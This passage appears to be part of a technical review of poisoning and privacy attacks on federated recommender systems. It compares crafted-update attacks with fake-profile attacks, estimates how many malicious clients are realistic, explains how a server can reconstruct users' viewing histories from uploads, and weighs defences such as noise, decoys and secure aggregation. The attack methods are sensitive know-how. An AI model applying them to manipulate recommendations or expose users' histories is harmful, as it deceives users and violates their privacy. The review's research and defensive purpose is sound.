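While the target is outside the list, the slope is 1 and the attack pushes at full strength. Once the target scores 3 points above the last item in the list, the slope is only 0.05. The attack therefore nearly stops soon after the target enters a list, and Rong and colleagues attribute its small side effects to this. With 10% malicious clients, HR@10 on MovieLens-1M fell only from 59.4% to 59.0%.

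The resulting gradient usually exceeds the caps, so the attacker divides it among the malicious clients. Each client takes the rows for the target and a random selection of other items, favoring rows with larger norms. It scales down any row whose norm exceeds 1 and leaves the remainder for the next client. A client keeps the same items in later rounds, as an honest client would. The cap on the number of rows barely weakens the attack. On MovieLens-100K, ER@5 stayed between 94% and 95% whether a client could send 20 rows or 100, consistent with the earlier point that promotion mainly requires changing one row. The number of malicious clients mattered far more. ER@5 was 0.4% with 2% malicious clients, 69% with 3% and 94% with 5%.

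Rong and colleagues then removed the public interactions and ran the attack again with 5% malicious clients.

| Dataset | ER@5 with 1% of interactions public | ER@5 with none public |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 94.0% | 0% |
| MovieLens-1M | 96.6% | 0% |
| Steam-200K | 98.4% | 0% |

This ablation suggests that keeping most interactions private offers little protection once a few leak. An average MovieLens-1M user revealed between one and two films. In Steam-200K, 1% of the interactions is at most 1,147, spread over 3,753 users, so at least two thirds of the users revealed nothing. The attack can't have known these users' individual tastes, yet the target entered nearly everyone's list. Raising the public share to 10% on MovieLens-100K added only five points. The few public interactions must have given the attacker a rough idea of the users' collective tastes, which is all that the formula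 for the ideal row requires.

In the experiments, the public interactions were a random sample of each user's history. Real likes and comments come disproportionately from active users, so the estimate could be more skewed. Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) object more generally in *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems* that assuming access to public interactions breaks the federated protocol, in which no client sees another's interactions.

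Later attacks used invented users instead of leaked data. One is A-ra, the attack with random user vectors described earlier. Rong and colleagues justified the random draws by assuming that real user vectors point evenly in all directions. In matrix factorisation this assumption would defeat the attack, because the user vectors would pull the target in every direction and the pulls would cancel out. A-ra works because the recommender it attacks computes scores with a neural network whose weights the clients also train. The malicious updates can change those weights so that the network gives the target a high score whatever the user vector. The invented vectors are also very short, typically about 0.03 in length, so the network in effect learns to recommend the target to a user about whom it has no information.

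Updates from honest phones that have drawn the target as an unchosen item still counteract A-ra. The same paper calls the owners of these phones hard users, and its second attack, A-hum, concentrates on them. A-hum starts from the same random vectors, adjusts each in 30 small steps to lower the score it gives the target, and then computes the update that would raise the target's score for these users. With 0.1% malicious clients (about six) on MovieLens-1M, ER@5 at the end of training was 57% for A-hum and 23% for A-ra. With 0.2% or more, the two attacks were about as effective as with 0.5%, where both put the target in every user's list.

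PSMU, an attack by Yuan and colleagues, makes the invented users more realistic. A malicious client picks 30 items at random, treats them as an invented user's choices, and fits a user vector to them using the downloaded item vectors. The recommender treats these users much like real ones, even though real people don't choose at random. Yuan and colleagues compared the ten items it recommended most often to real users with the ten it recommended most often to invented ones. The two lists were identical on Amazon music. On MovieLens they shared nine of ten films, giving a Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by distinct items across both lists) of 0.82.

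The client then computes an update that lifts the target above the invented user's current top recommendations and above the target's closest substitutes, which are high-scoring items with similar vectors. Without the comparison to substitutes, the attack still worked but took longer. The client invents a new user in the next round, so a few clients can represent many different people. Three malicious clients were enough to put the target into every MovieLens user's top five when the recommender was neural collaborative filtering, and two were enough with a graph-based model. On Amazon music, the same result took twelve clients and four clients, respectively.

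PIECK's other version uses the vectors of the popular items it has found in place of the hidden user vectors. This is reasonable because training builds a popular item's vector from the vectors of the many people who chose it. On MovieLens-100K, 62% of users had watched the film whose vector changed fastest, and 98% had watched at least one of the ten fastest-changing films. The vectors of these ten films therefore summarize almost all users fairly well, and the attacker routinely downloads them.

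### Choosing who sees the target

An attacker who wants only certain people to see an item can't rely on the average user. The subgroup attack of Yan and colleagues is aimed at everyone who has interacted with all of a few chosen items, such as particular medicines. The attacker never learns who these people are, but uses public information about the items to invent some users who chose the medicines and others who chose random other items. The attacker then computes an update that promotes the target item to the first group and demotes it to the second.

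This basic version failed completely in the tests because tastes overlap too much and the two objectives conflict. Yan and colleagues therefore push the vectors of the two invented groups apart, extend the list of medicines with items that have similar vectors, and pull the target's vector towards the extended list. During training, they also adjust the weight on each group according to the target's current rank in that group.

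The table gives the results with 0.1% malicious clients on MovieLens-1M and 0.2% on the two smaller datasets.

| Dataset | ER@5, target group | ER@5, everyone else | ER@10, target group | ER@10, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 12.3% |
| Steam-200K | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 57.7% |

The attack always reaches its target group, but it isn't very selective when the recommendation lists are longer. The groups are also small. The target-group percentages in the Steam comparison are all close to multiples of 1/61, which suggests a group of 61 users. An exposure of 6.3% among the other users would then mean about 230 people, almost four times the size of the target group. Attackers seem able to reach a minority with invented users, but not without also reaching many people outside it.

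Sequential recommenders predict a user's next choice from the order of previous ones, and many have no user vector for an attacker to estimate. Instead, a shared network infers the user's taste from their history, so the hidden information is the histories themselves. *DARTS* (Qin, Luo and Chu, 2025) found that earlier promotion attacks had only limited success against such systems. Its own attack relies on real histories from the small share of devices that the attacker controls.

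For each of these histories, DARTS finds the item whose vector most affects the prediction of the target. It tries up to nine similar items as replacements and keeps the one that makes the target most likely to come next. The client then computes the gradient that would raise the target's score further after this altered history. A second loss pulls the target's vector towards the average vector of the items in the real history and away from the vectors of randomly drawn items the user never chose. Qin and colleagues' method doesn't need anyone else's data, but it does need genuine behaviour to start from, so it suits an attacker with compromised devices better than one who has only fake users.

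### Which private information mattered

All of these attackers have the model's structure and the item vectors. They differ in what else they need.

| Attack | What else the attacker must have | What stands in for the hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Each item's popularity level, and data on the malicious clients for computing honest updates | The vectors of popular items |
| FedRecAttack | About 1% of real interactions | User vectors fitted to those interactions |
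| A-ra and A-hum | Nothing, but the recommender must use a trainable scoring network | Random user vectors, which A-hum adjusts |
| PSMU | Nothing | Users invented from random items |
| PIECK | Nothing, but a client must take part three times before it attacks | The items that move furthest |
| PoisonFRS | Nothing | The items least like the average item |
| Subgroup attack | A few items that the intended audience chooses | Users invented from those items |
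| DARTS | Real histories on compromised devices | Those histories, with one item replaced |

Attackers who wanted to promote an item to all users gained little from knowing who had interacted with which items. They also didn't need the honest clients' updates, which would be essential for steering a model to an exact position in one round. They needed to know what users have in common, which every participant can learn from the item vectors. The zeros in the FedRecAttack ablation show that this particular method had no other way of learning this. Private histories become somewhat more useful to attackers who care which users see the item, or when the recommender works from sequences.

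It is harder to tell how well the substitutes work, because the attacks' success rates change drastically when other researchers repeat them. The table compares the ER@5 of four attacks in two sets of tests, both with 0.1% malicious clients and no defence. Yin and colleagues used a recommender whose only shared parameters are item vectors, while Yan and colleagues used one with a shared scoring network.

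| Attack | Yin and colleagues, MovieLens-10M | Yan and colleagues, MovieLens-1M, target group | Yan and colleagues, MovieLens-1M, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FedRecAttack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PSMU | 0% | 100% | 32% |
| PoisonFRS | 100% | 10% | 0.02% |

PSMU more likely failed in Yin and colleagues' tests because their system had no scoring network than because the data was sparse. PSMU and PipAttack both upload changes to the network's weights as well as to the target's vector, and Yin and colleagues' system had no such weights to change. They blame sparse data, from which random choices can't reproduce realistic users, but PSMU succeeded on Amazon music, where only 0.09% of the table's cells are full, and all four of their datasets are denser than that. PoisonFRS, by contrast, relies on scores being dot products. Multiplying an item's vector by 10 multiplies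 a dot product by 10, but it has no such simple effect on the output of a neural network.

Some attacks fail even when there is a network to poison. On Steam-200K, Yan and colleagues measured an ER@5 of 0 for PipAttack and 2% for PSMU in the target group. FedRecAttack's failures are less surprising, since in its own paper's tests on MovieLens-100K it achieved almost nothing with 1% malicious clients, ten times the share in these tests. Yet with 0.1% on Steam-200K, Yin and colleagues measured 91% for it. An attacker who knows nothing about the users can evidently succeed, but has to match the method to how the recommender computes its scores, which the attacker can learn from the software on any client's device.

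## How far apart the two attacks are in experiments and in practice

Experiments that compare the two attacks usually give each the same number of malicious participants and measure how many honest users see the target item. The FedRecAttack paper reports one of the widest gaps. On MovieLens-100K, Rong and colleagues compare their crafted updates with two optimised data poisoning attacks, by Li and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. The data poisoning attacks have access to every interaction, while FedRecAttack has access to 1% of them. The table gives ER@10.

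| Malicious users | Fake data, Li and colleagues | Fake data, Huang and colleagues | FedRecAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 3% | 0.14% | 1.11% | 74.5% |
| 5% | 0.33% | 2.06% | 94.8% |

The dataset has 943 users. In the last row, 47 malicious users reached about 890 people with crafted updates and 19 with the better fake profiles. When 1% of users were malicious, the fake profiles did slightly better, reaching about two people while crafted updates reached about one.

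This comparison is weaker than it looks because the table apparently covers attacks on two different systems, which may account for some of the gap. All eight data poisoning figures match, to four decimal places, figures that Huang and colleagues had published the year before for unpopular target films. Huang and colleagues tested their attack on a neural recommender with central training, whereas Rong and colleagues ran FedRecAttack on federated matrix factorisation.

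### Fake users inside the same federated system

The same paper has a fairer test, in which fake users with invented interactions run the normal client software in the federated system that FedRecAttack also attacks. The profiles follow the fixed rules described earlier: random filler items, a few popular ones (bandwagon), or only popular ones. The table shows ER@10 with 5% malicious users. Its third column is an estimate of how many honest clients sample an obscure item as one their user didn't choose, which lowers its ranking.

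| Dataset | Fake users | Honest clients pushing the item down | Random | Bandwagon | Popular | FedRecAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 47 | 59 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 94.8% |
| MovieLens-1M | 302 | 270 | 0.02% | 0% | 5.0% | 97.0% |
| Steam-200K | 188 | 22 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 76.4% | 98.5% |

On Steam, fake users who owned only the target and the best-known games (bandwagon profiles) got the target recommended to 76% of real users. With 10% fake users, that rose to 89%. This simple attack was effective, although crafted updates did better.

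Rong and colleagues observe that denser datasets are harder to attack. The worked example of fake and honest rows suggests a more specific reason, because fake interactions there stop raising an item's score at $\ln(n_f/n_h)$, where $n_f$ fake users pull the item up and $n_h$ honest ones push it down. The ratio $n_f/n_h$ is 0.8 on MovieLens-100K, 1.1 on MovieLens-1M and 8.4 on Steam. This ordering matches the results for the larger two datasets and comes close for the smallest. With twice as many fake users, and so twice the ratio, the popular profiles reached 0.8%, 16% and 85% on the three datasets.

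FedRecAttack starts to work on MovieLens-100K with between 19 and 28 malicious clients. On the same dataset, an attack with 94 fake profiles still scored below 1%, so crafted updates needed less than a third as many participants as fake profiles would.

The ratio can be written in terms of the service itself. If fake users number a share $\rho$ of the real ones, the catalogue has $M$ items, and an average client draws $b$ unchosen items, then

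$$\frac{n_f}{n_h} = \frac{\rho M}{b}$$

The number of users cancels out. For a given percentage of fake users, fake data should work best where the catalogue is large and histories are short. A shop with a million products whose clients each draw 100 would have a ratio of 10 with only 0.1% fake users, slightly above Steam's ratio with 5%. The formula leaves out competition from other items, so it can't predict exposure by itself. On Yelp, the ratio with 5% fake users is about 33, yet popular profiles reached only 18% of users in a test described below.

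### When the attacker has very few clients

The gap is widest when very few clients are malicious. Yin and colleagues tested PoisonFRS on four datasets with 0.03% to 0.5% fake users, under six aggregation rules. They compared it with five kinds of fake profile. Three follow the fixed rules above, and the other two, RAPU-G and RAPU-R, come from research on attacks that use incomplete interaction data against central recommenders.

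The highest ER@5 among the 480 results for fake interactions is 6%. Every result above zero came from Steam or Yelp with 0.5% fake users. PoisonFRS reached between 68% and 100% of users in 93 of its 96 tests. The three exceptions, at 19% to 38%, were all on MovieLens-10M with about 21 fake users.

Two things help explain why PoisonFRS succeeds on Steam with a single malicious client (0.03% of the users). First, the target is the item with the fewest ratings, and the server averages the rows for each item separately, so the malicious row is averaged with only about 22 honest rows instead of 3,753. Second, the malicious row is larger, because an honest client multiplies its gradient by the step size, 0.05, before uploading it, while a PoisonFRS client uploads the full difference between the target's current vector and the position the attacker wants.

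If all 23 clients take part and the honest rows are comparatively small, averaging moves the target 1/23 of the remaining distance in each round. The target is halfway there after 16 of the attack's 250 rounds. With one fake user who only supplies interactions, the target's score would instead stop rising at $\ln(1/22)$, or −3.1.

At 0.5%, there are 19 fake users and 22 honest clients. The ratio is nearly the same on MovieLens-1M with 5% fake users, where popular profiles reached 5%. On Steam, they reached 1% to 6%, depending on the aggregation rule.

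Rong and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested A-ra and A-hum, their attacks based on invented user vectors. With about 30 malicious clients on MovieLens-1M and 17 on a dataset of Amazon digital music, random fake profiles had no effect, while both crafted attacks reached almost every user within a few epochs. Honest clients drew four unchosen items for every chosen one, so by the same estimate about 860 of them were lowering the score of an obscure film and 46 that of an obscure album, outnumbering the fake profiles in both cases.

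With more fake users, whether an attack uses fake interactions or crafted updates matters less than how well it suits the system. Yin and colleagues also ran larger attacks on Yelp, with a plain average as the aggregation rule. The table gives the ER@5 for each attack, with the three that use fake interactions first, followed by those that use crafted updates.

| Fake users | Popular | Bandwagon | RAPU-G | PipAttack | FedRecAttack | PoisonFRS |
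|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 18% | 59% | 75% |
| 5% | 18% | 43% | 34% | 16% | 48% | 80% |
| 10% | 23% | 62% | 44% | 24% | 56% | 81% |

In the last row, the bandwagon profiles did better than PipAttack and FedRecAttack. PSMU, another attack with crafted updates, reached no users at any attack size. But 10% of Yelp's users is about 1,460 fake accounts, and PoisonFRS reached 72% of users with four fake accounts.

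### What the comparisons leave out

In these tests, attacks differ in what the attacker knows as well as in what the client sends. Yin and colleagues test all the attacks on one system, but most of their fake profiles are built without considering how the recommender will respond. Optimised profiles can do much better. In Fang and colleagues' experiments on centrally trained recommenders with Yelp data, adding 1% fake users got an average target recommended to 44.2% of users, compared with 6% in the table for a dataset of similar size. But the two studies used different recommenders and targets, and Fang and colleagues' attacker saw all the ratings, so the difference can't be attributed to the profiles alone.

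A clean experiment would give both attackers the same information about the same system and change only whether the client runs the normal software. The A-ra tests come closest. They include both random fake profiles and explicit boosting, the part of PipAttack that raises the malicious clients' own scores for the target, and neither method uses outside information. Explicit boosting had a slight effect that faded in the second half of training, and the random profiles had no effect. On this evidence, being able to craft updates helps little by itself when 0.5% of clients are malicious. The large gains come from using the item vectors to decide what to craft. Someone with a federated client could also use those vectors to choose fake interactions, but none of these promotion tests includes such an attacker.

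The choice of target probably favours crafted updates as well. PipAttack, A-ra and PoisonFRS all promote the least popular items, and Zhang and colleagues describe the one in the PipAttack tests as the hardest possible item to promote. But such an item is easy to move when the server averages each item separately, because it has the fewest honest rows to outweigh, even though it starts furthest from anyone's list. Using fake data on MovieLens-100K, Huang and colleagues got unpopular films into slightly more lists than randomly chosen ones (2.1% against 1.5% with 5% fake users). They suggest that unpopular films have fewer similar films competing with them. A seller with a moderately popular product might find crafted updates much less effective than the results for these three attacks imply.

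It is also unclear how much each attack harms the recommender. In the FedRecAttack paper, accuracy is much lower under PipAttack than under FedRecAttack, but probably because PipAttack and the other rival attacks ran on a less accurate base recommender. All four rivals have an HR@10 between 43% and 45%, whatever the number of malicious clients, against 59% without an attack. Even the three that reached no users with 10% malicious clients show accuracy a quarter lower. If the base recommenders did differ, the comparison doesn't measure the damage the rivals did. In the PipAttack paper's own tests, fake interactions reduced accuracy more than crafted updates did.

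Attacks also tend to do worse in a competitor's tests than in their inventors' own. PipAttack reached every MovieLens user with 10% malicious clients in its own paper, but 24% of Yelp users in the table above. Different data and recommenders explain some of this, but some results look like noise or poor tuning. When Yin and colleagues ran FedRecAttack on Yelp with a median as the aggregation rule, its exposure rose from 26% with 0.05% fake users to 63% with 0.1%, then fell to 31% with 0.5%, though five times as many attackers shouldn't halve the effect. Huang and colleagues averaged 30 training runs for each result because their neural recommender was unstable, whereas Yin and colleagues' tables give single figures with no measure of spread.

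The datasets are small or old. MovieLens-100K dates from the late 1990s, and MovieLens-20M, the largest in these comparisons, has 138,493 users. By the ratio above, having few users doesn't in itself make an attack look stronger or weaker. The small catalogues matter more, because a live shop or video service may offer hundreds of times as many items as Steam-200K's 5,134. That would leave fewer honest clients to counteract an attack on each item, which would help both kinds of attacker.

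### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research on poisoning federated learning assumes far too many malicious clients. Some attacks need up to 25% of clients to be malicious. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean controlling 250 million devices. The researchers consider at most 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

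The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each device. That means buying phones at about $25 each and unlocking their software, renting a network of hijacked devices, or compromising a popular app. The attacker then has to avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or faking clicks on advertisements. An insider who could reach a tenth or more of the clients would probably also control the server. A data poisoner can reach more devices because they only need to change the data stored on each one.

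Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both attacks at these limits on classifiers, with a server that takes a plain average. The table shows accuracy.

| Task | No attack | Fake data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

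They conclude that production systems are much safer than the literature suggests. With existing robust aggregation rules, even 1% malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. But in every row of the table, crafted updates did more harm than poisoned data with a tenth as many malicious clients, so the results also support the view that model poisoning is the stronger attack.

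If a model poisoner attacking a recommender can likewise control only a tenth as many clients as a data poisoner, the fair comparison is between crafted updates from 0.05% of clients and fake interactions from 0.5%. Yin and colleagues' ER@5 figures for plain averaging are below.

| Dataset | Best fake interactions, 0.5% | PoisonFRS, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-200K | 3% | 99% |
| Yelp | 2% | 73% |
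| MovieLens-10M | 0% | 100% |
| MovieLens-20M | 0% | 99% |

Model poisoning still outperforms data poisoning, but this depends on the attacker being free to send update rows with large norms. FedRecAttack, which caps those norms, loses its advantage on MovieLens-100K when it has a tenth as many malicious clients as the data poisoning attack. It reached 0.1% of users with 1% malicious clients, while fake profiles built from popular items reached 0.8% with 10%.

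The reassuring findings of *Back to the Drawing Board* apply less easily to recommenders. The paper deals with untargeted attacks, which succeed by lowering accuracy, whereas a promotion attack can succeed without lowering it. FedRecAttack put its target in front of 97% of MovieLens-1M users while HR@10 fell by less than half a percentage point. Malicious clients in a recommender also compete only with clients whose updates include the same item, while in a classifier every client updates every parameter, so a malicious 0.01% has to compete with the other 99.99%.

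Suppose a service with a million users and 100,000 items picks 1,000 clients per round, and each client draws 30 items its user hasn't chosen. Honest clients then send a row for an obscure item in about three rounds out of ten. If 100 clients (0.01%) are malicious, at least one takes part in roughly every tenth round. It is usually the only client in that round with a row for the item, so the server's average for the item is just the malicious row. Unless the server limits the row's length, the attacker can move the item anywhere in a single round, and only a few ordinary honest rows will push it back before the next malicious client is selected.

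### Fake accounts instead of hijacked phones

The cost argument assumes that the attacker has to take over real users' devices. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, agree that controlling a large share of genuine clients is unrealistic in a system with millions of them, and propose adding fake ones instead. The attacker picks a model with low accuracy, and in every round the fake clients upload enlarged updates that drag the shared model towards it. The attack significantly reduced accuracy even when the server limited the length of updates. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at one end of a range of attacks by cost and impact because it requires the least knowledge and ability. The paper also considers fake clients a realistic threat, and Yin and colleagues make the same case for recommenders.

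Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep out mass fake accounts, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its account checks before it deploys federated learning. That advice is reasonable for attacks that need millions of accounts, but it addresses PoisonFRS less well. PoisonFRS needed only about 42 fake users among MovieLens-20M's 138,493, and a check that stops most fake accounts could still let 42 through.

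Mao and colleagues point out that many services limit registrations per device or internet address, and that acquiring and running many accounts takes money and labour. They also stress that an attacker who needs fewer accounts must still get past bot detection and checks on the timing of activity. These obstacles apply to both kinds of attack. A model poisoner must also make the server accept updates from altered software, which an operator can make harder by having devices prove that they run the genuine app. On a service with such checks, a thousand accounts that click normally might be cheaper than ten that upload crafted updates. None of the experiments measures costs in money, so they can't show which attack a seller with a fixed budget would choose.

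### From simulations to live services

Yang, Gong and Cai tested fake interactions on YouTube, Amazon and three other live services in 2017, whereas the tests of crafted updates described here all replay public datasets. Most users of those services could not have uploaded a crafted update, because a centrally trained recommender accepts only interactions from them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues name three production uses of federated learning: next-word prediction in Gboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. None of them recommends items from a catalogue. In their 2022 paper on A-ra, Rong and colleagues wrote that federated recommenders were coming into wider use, but gave no example of a running service. Three years later, Mi and colleagues wrote that research had focused on basic settings and that the lack of work on practical ones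 was severely limiting deployment. The live trial by Slokom and Bellogin had 22 participants, so one malicious participant would have been 4.5% of the clients. That is 450 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on a large service.

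## What the operator can no longer inspect

A federated operator that suspects an attack cannot read every account's history, as a central operator could, because it has no interaction table. Measures that protect users' privacy also hide much of what it does receive. This makes attackers harder to find and their damage harder to undo.

### Finding fake profiles in a full table

Fake profiles built by the same rule resemble one another more than real people's histories do. *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2009) uses this similarity to find them without labelled examples. One such detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) describes a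 version that gives each user three coordinates, which measure how closely the user follows the three strongest patterns of taste. A profile padded with random films follows none of them and lands near the origin. The detector flags the 10% of users closest to the origin.

Shams and Leith report that the detector detects more than 90% of attacks, whatever the number of fake users or filler items. But it always flags a tenth of the users, so it raises false alarms whenever fewer than a tenth are fake. With the 943 real users of MovieLens-100K and 47 fake ones, it flags 99 accounts, of which at least 52 are real. It also becomes less accurate when attackers make their profiles less alike.

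Shams and Leith's own detector watches the item instead of the accounts. When a block of new ratings arrives for an item with vector $\mathbf{v}$, training with a squared error and fixed user vectors moves the item by

$$\Delta\mathbf{v} = \Big(\lambda \mathbf{I} + \sum_{u \in \text{old, new}} \mathbf{w}_u\mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1} \sum_{u \in \text{new}} (r_u - \mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{w}_u$$

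where $r_u$ is the rating from user $u$. Suppose every user's vector is the single number 1, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 100 genuine ratings have put the item at 3. Twenty fake ratings of 5 move it by 20 × 2 / 120.1, or 0.33. Twenty genuine ratings that average 3.1 move it by 0.017. The detector sorts users into groups with similar tastes, measures the item's distance from one of the groups, and discards any block of ratings that increases the distance by more than a threshold.

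In their tests, this worked better than the PCA detector, including against attackers who rated the target slightly below the maximum to avoid notice. However, the tests used items with at least 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users, so they provide little evidence of how well it works for the obscure items that many promotion attacks target.

Other detectors look for bursts of ratings, assuming that fake profiles arrive within a short time. Shams and Leith note that one of these detectors was tested only on items with at least 500 ratings. When any detector flags suspect ratings, the operator can delete them and retrain.

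All these checks need ratings, user vectors or rating times, which stay on users' phones in a federated system. The server also decides when each client trains, so upload times reveal little about when users watched anything. The server holds the item vectors and could look for sudden jumps, but it has no groups of users to compare them against, and item vectors also move a lot during normal training.

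### What one upload shows

A server that receives each client's update separately sees which rows are non-zero and the length and direction of each row. In plain matrix factorisation, after one local step without noise, the row for every chosen item points directly away from the user's vector, and the row for every unchosen item points in the same direction as it. The upload therefore splits into two groups of rows. For example, Ana's phone uploaded (−1, −0.5) for film A, which Ana had watched, and (1, 0.5) for film B, which Ana hadn't.

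The rows alone don't show which group of items Ana watched, because reversing her vector and swapping all the labels would produce the same numbers. But many systems draw several unchosen items for each chosen one. If the ratio is four to one, the smaller group is Ana's viewing history.

A server could reconstruct every client's viewing history and then compare the histories much as a central operator does. This would reveal fake users who all chose the same target item and the same popular items, but it would also expose what honest users had watched.

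Without reconstructing histories, the server can only look for unusual uploads, and honest uploads already vary widely. The average user has 106 interactions in MovieLens-100K, 31 in Steam-200K and 8 in a dataset of Amazon phone products. With four unchosen items for each chosen one, the average client uploads about 530, 155 and 40 rows, respectively. If two Amazon clients each sent rows for 40 items drawn at random from the 5,970 in the catalogue, they would share 0.27 items on average. Popular products raise the overlap, but many pairs of honest clients would still have no shared rows to compare.

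Gradient rows also vary in length, because the gradient is large when the model predicts a person's preferences badly, so someone with unusual tastes can look like an attacker. In the *FedAttack* experiments, most of the outlying gradients came from honest clients.

### Reading honest users' histories

Uploads can reveal exact ratings, not just which items a person chose. Chai and colleagues prove this for plain gradient steps without noise. Any one row of an upload reveals the direction of the user's vector, leaving only its length unknown. The server can solve for the length from that upload and the next, because it has the formula the phone used to adjust the vector between them. It can then calculate the prediction and the prediction error for each film and add the two to get the rating.

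Updates from neural recommenders are harder to interpret, especially when a phone trains for many steps before uploading. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about its users. The server can identify the items a client trained on from the non-zero rows in its update, but it must still infer which of them the user chose. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) also stresses this distinction.

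The server labels the items at random in the known ratio of one to four and trains a copy of the model on these labels. It then compares the resulting item vectors with the uploaded ones. The labels are probably right for the items whose vectors are closest, so the server keeps those labels and guesses the rest again.

The attack had an F1 score between 0.59 and 0.67 on neural collaborative filtering (NCF) and between 0.39 and 0.60 on LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing. On MovieLens, the attack worked better on people with few interactions.

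*RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) replaced the random guessing with optimisation. The server simulates the phone's training, treating each label as a number it can adjust. It changes the labels and its guess at the user's vector until the simulated upload matches the real one. Against NCF on MovieLens-100K, this raised the F1 score from 0.59 to 0.98.

On Steam it rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Pham and colleagues used a version of the data in which users average 10 interactions instead of 31, and shorter histories are probably easier to reconstruct. They also attacked one upload per user, starting from random model parameters, so the results don't measure how well the method works late in training.

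*RAIFLE* also covers a dishonest server that alters the items' features to make reconstruction easier. Pham and colleagues tried this only on search ranking, where clients share a ranking model instead of sending a row per item. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a chosen item above an unchosen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test, replacing the features with random noise raised the AUC from 0.54 to 1.00. The server didn't need to tamper in the recommender tests, where the AUC was already 0.998 on MovieLens and 0.960 on Steam because a separate row for each item reveals so much.

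### Decoys, noise and encrypted sums

A client can hide which items a person used by also uploading rows for other items. Chai and colleagues had clients encrypt a row for every film, with zeros for the unrated ones. For 610 users and 2,560 films, one training pass took 5,786 seconds, compared with 335 seconds when clients sent only rows for rated films. Chai and colleagues suggested a compromise in which clients also send rows for some of the unrated films.

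*FastPFRec* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has some clients train on decoys, marking as chosen about 10% of the items a user never touched. In a catalogue the size of Steam-200K's, that is about 510 false interactions next to 31 real ones. Honest clients would then be doing what a data poisoner does, and a history that looks invented would no longer be grounds for suspicion. Decoys may also have a benefit. If all 3,753 clients used them, around 375 would promote any given obscure game, and a handful of attackers would be a smaller share of the clients promoting it.

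Clients can also add random noise to their uploads, which blurs the directions and lengths of the rows. The table shows how the noise affected Yuan and colleagues' attack and the accuracy of recommendations. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number.

| Dataset and recommender | Attack F1: no noise | 0.01 | 0.1 | HR@10: no noise | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
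| MovieLens-100K, NCF | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 36.9% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Steam-200K, NCF | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 66.5% | 45.2% | 22.2% |
| Amazon phones, NCF | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 21.8% | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 40.7% | 36.6% | 31.4% |
| Steam-200K, LightGCN | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 69.4% | 68.9% | 51.2% |
| Amazon phones, LightGCN | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 18.0% | 17.2% | 15.6% |

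Yuan and colleagues conclude that noise reduces accuracy too much, which is true of NCF. With LightGCN on Steam, however, the lower noise level weakened the attack by more than 40% and reduced accuracy by half a percentage point.

How much the noise hinders inspection depends on the size of the crafted rows. At the higher noise level, the noise in a row of 64 numbers has a typical length of 0.8. A crafted row of length 10 would still stand out, but one of length 1 would be hard to tell from an honest row. Reducing the noise makes rows easier to inspect, but also easier for the server to exploit. Pham and colleagues describe a privacy budget of 500 as typical in practice (a lower budget means more noise). With that budget, the attack in *RAIFLE* still reached an AUC of 0.74 on MovieLens and 0.90 on Steam, while with a budget of 1 it did no better than guessing.

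Yuan and colleagues propose a different protection, a penalty that limits how much each phone changes the shared item vectors, so that more of the learning happens in the private user vector. With NCF on MovieLens, a moderate penalty made the attack no better than guessing without reducing recommendation accuracy. On Steam, achieving the same protection lowered HR@10 by about seven percentage points. *RAIFLE* still scored above guessing against this defence, with an F1 of 0.38 on MovieLens. Unlike noise, the penalty might make poisoning easier to spot, because honest rows would be shorter and the server could set a tighter limit on length, but Yuan and colleagues tested it only against privacy attacks.

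Secure aggregation avoids the loss of accuracy by using cryptography to show the server only the sum of the clients' updates. For matrix factorisation, *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Masks* (2021) describes a choice between the overhead of encryption and the accuracy lost to noise. With only a sum, the server can't compare clients' updates, count the rows in each or scale down a large one. The design of Chai and colleagues also hides the item vectors. The clients share a key that the server lacks, and the server updates the vectors in encrypted form, so it couldn't detect a tenfold increase in a target item's vector. Their security analysis assumes that all users are honest.

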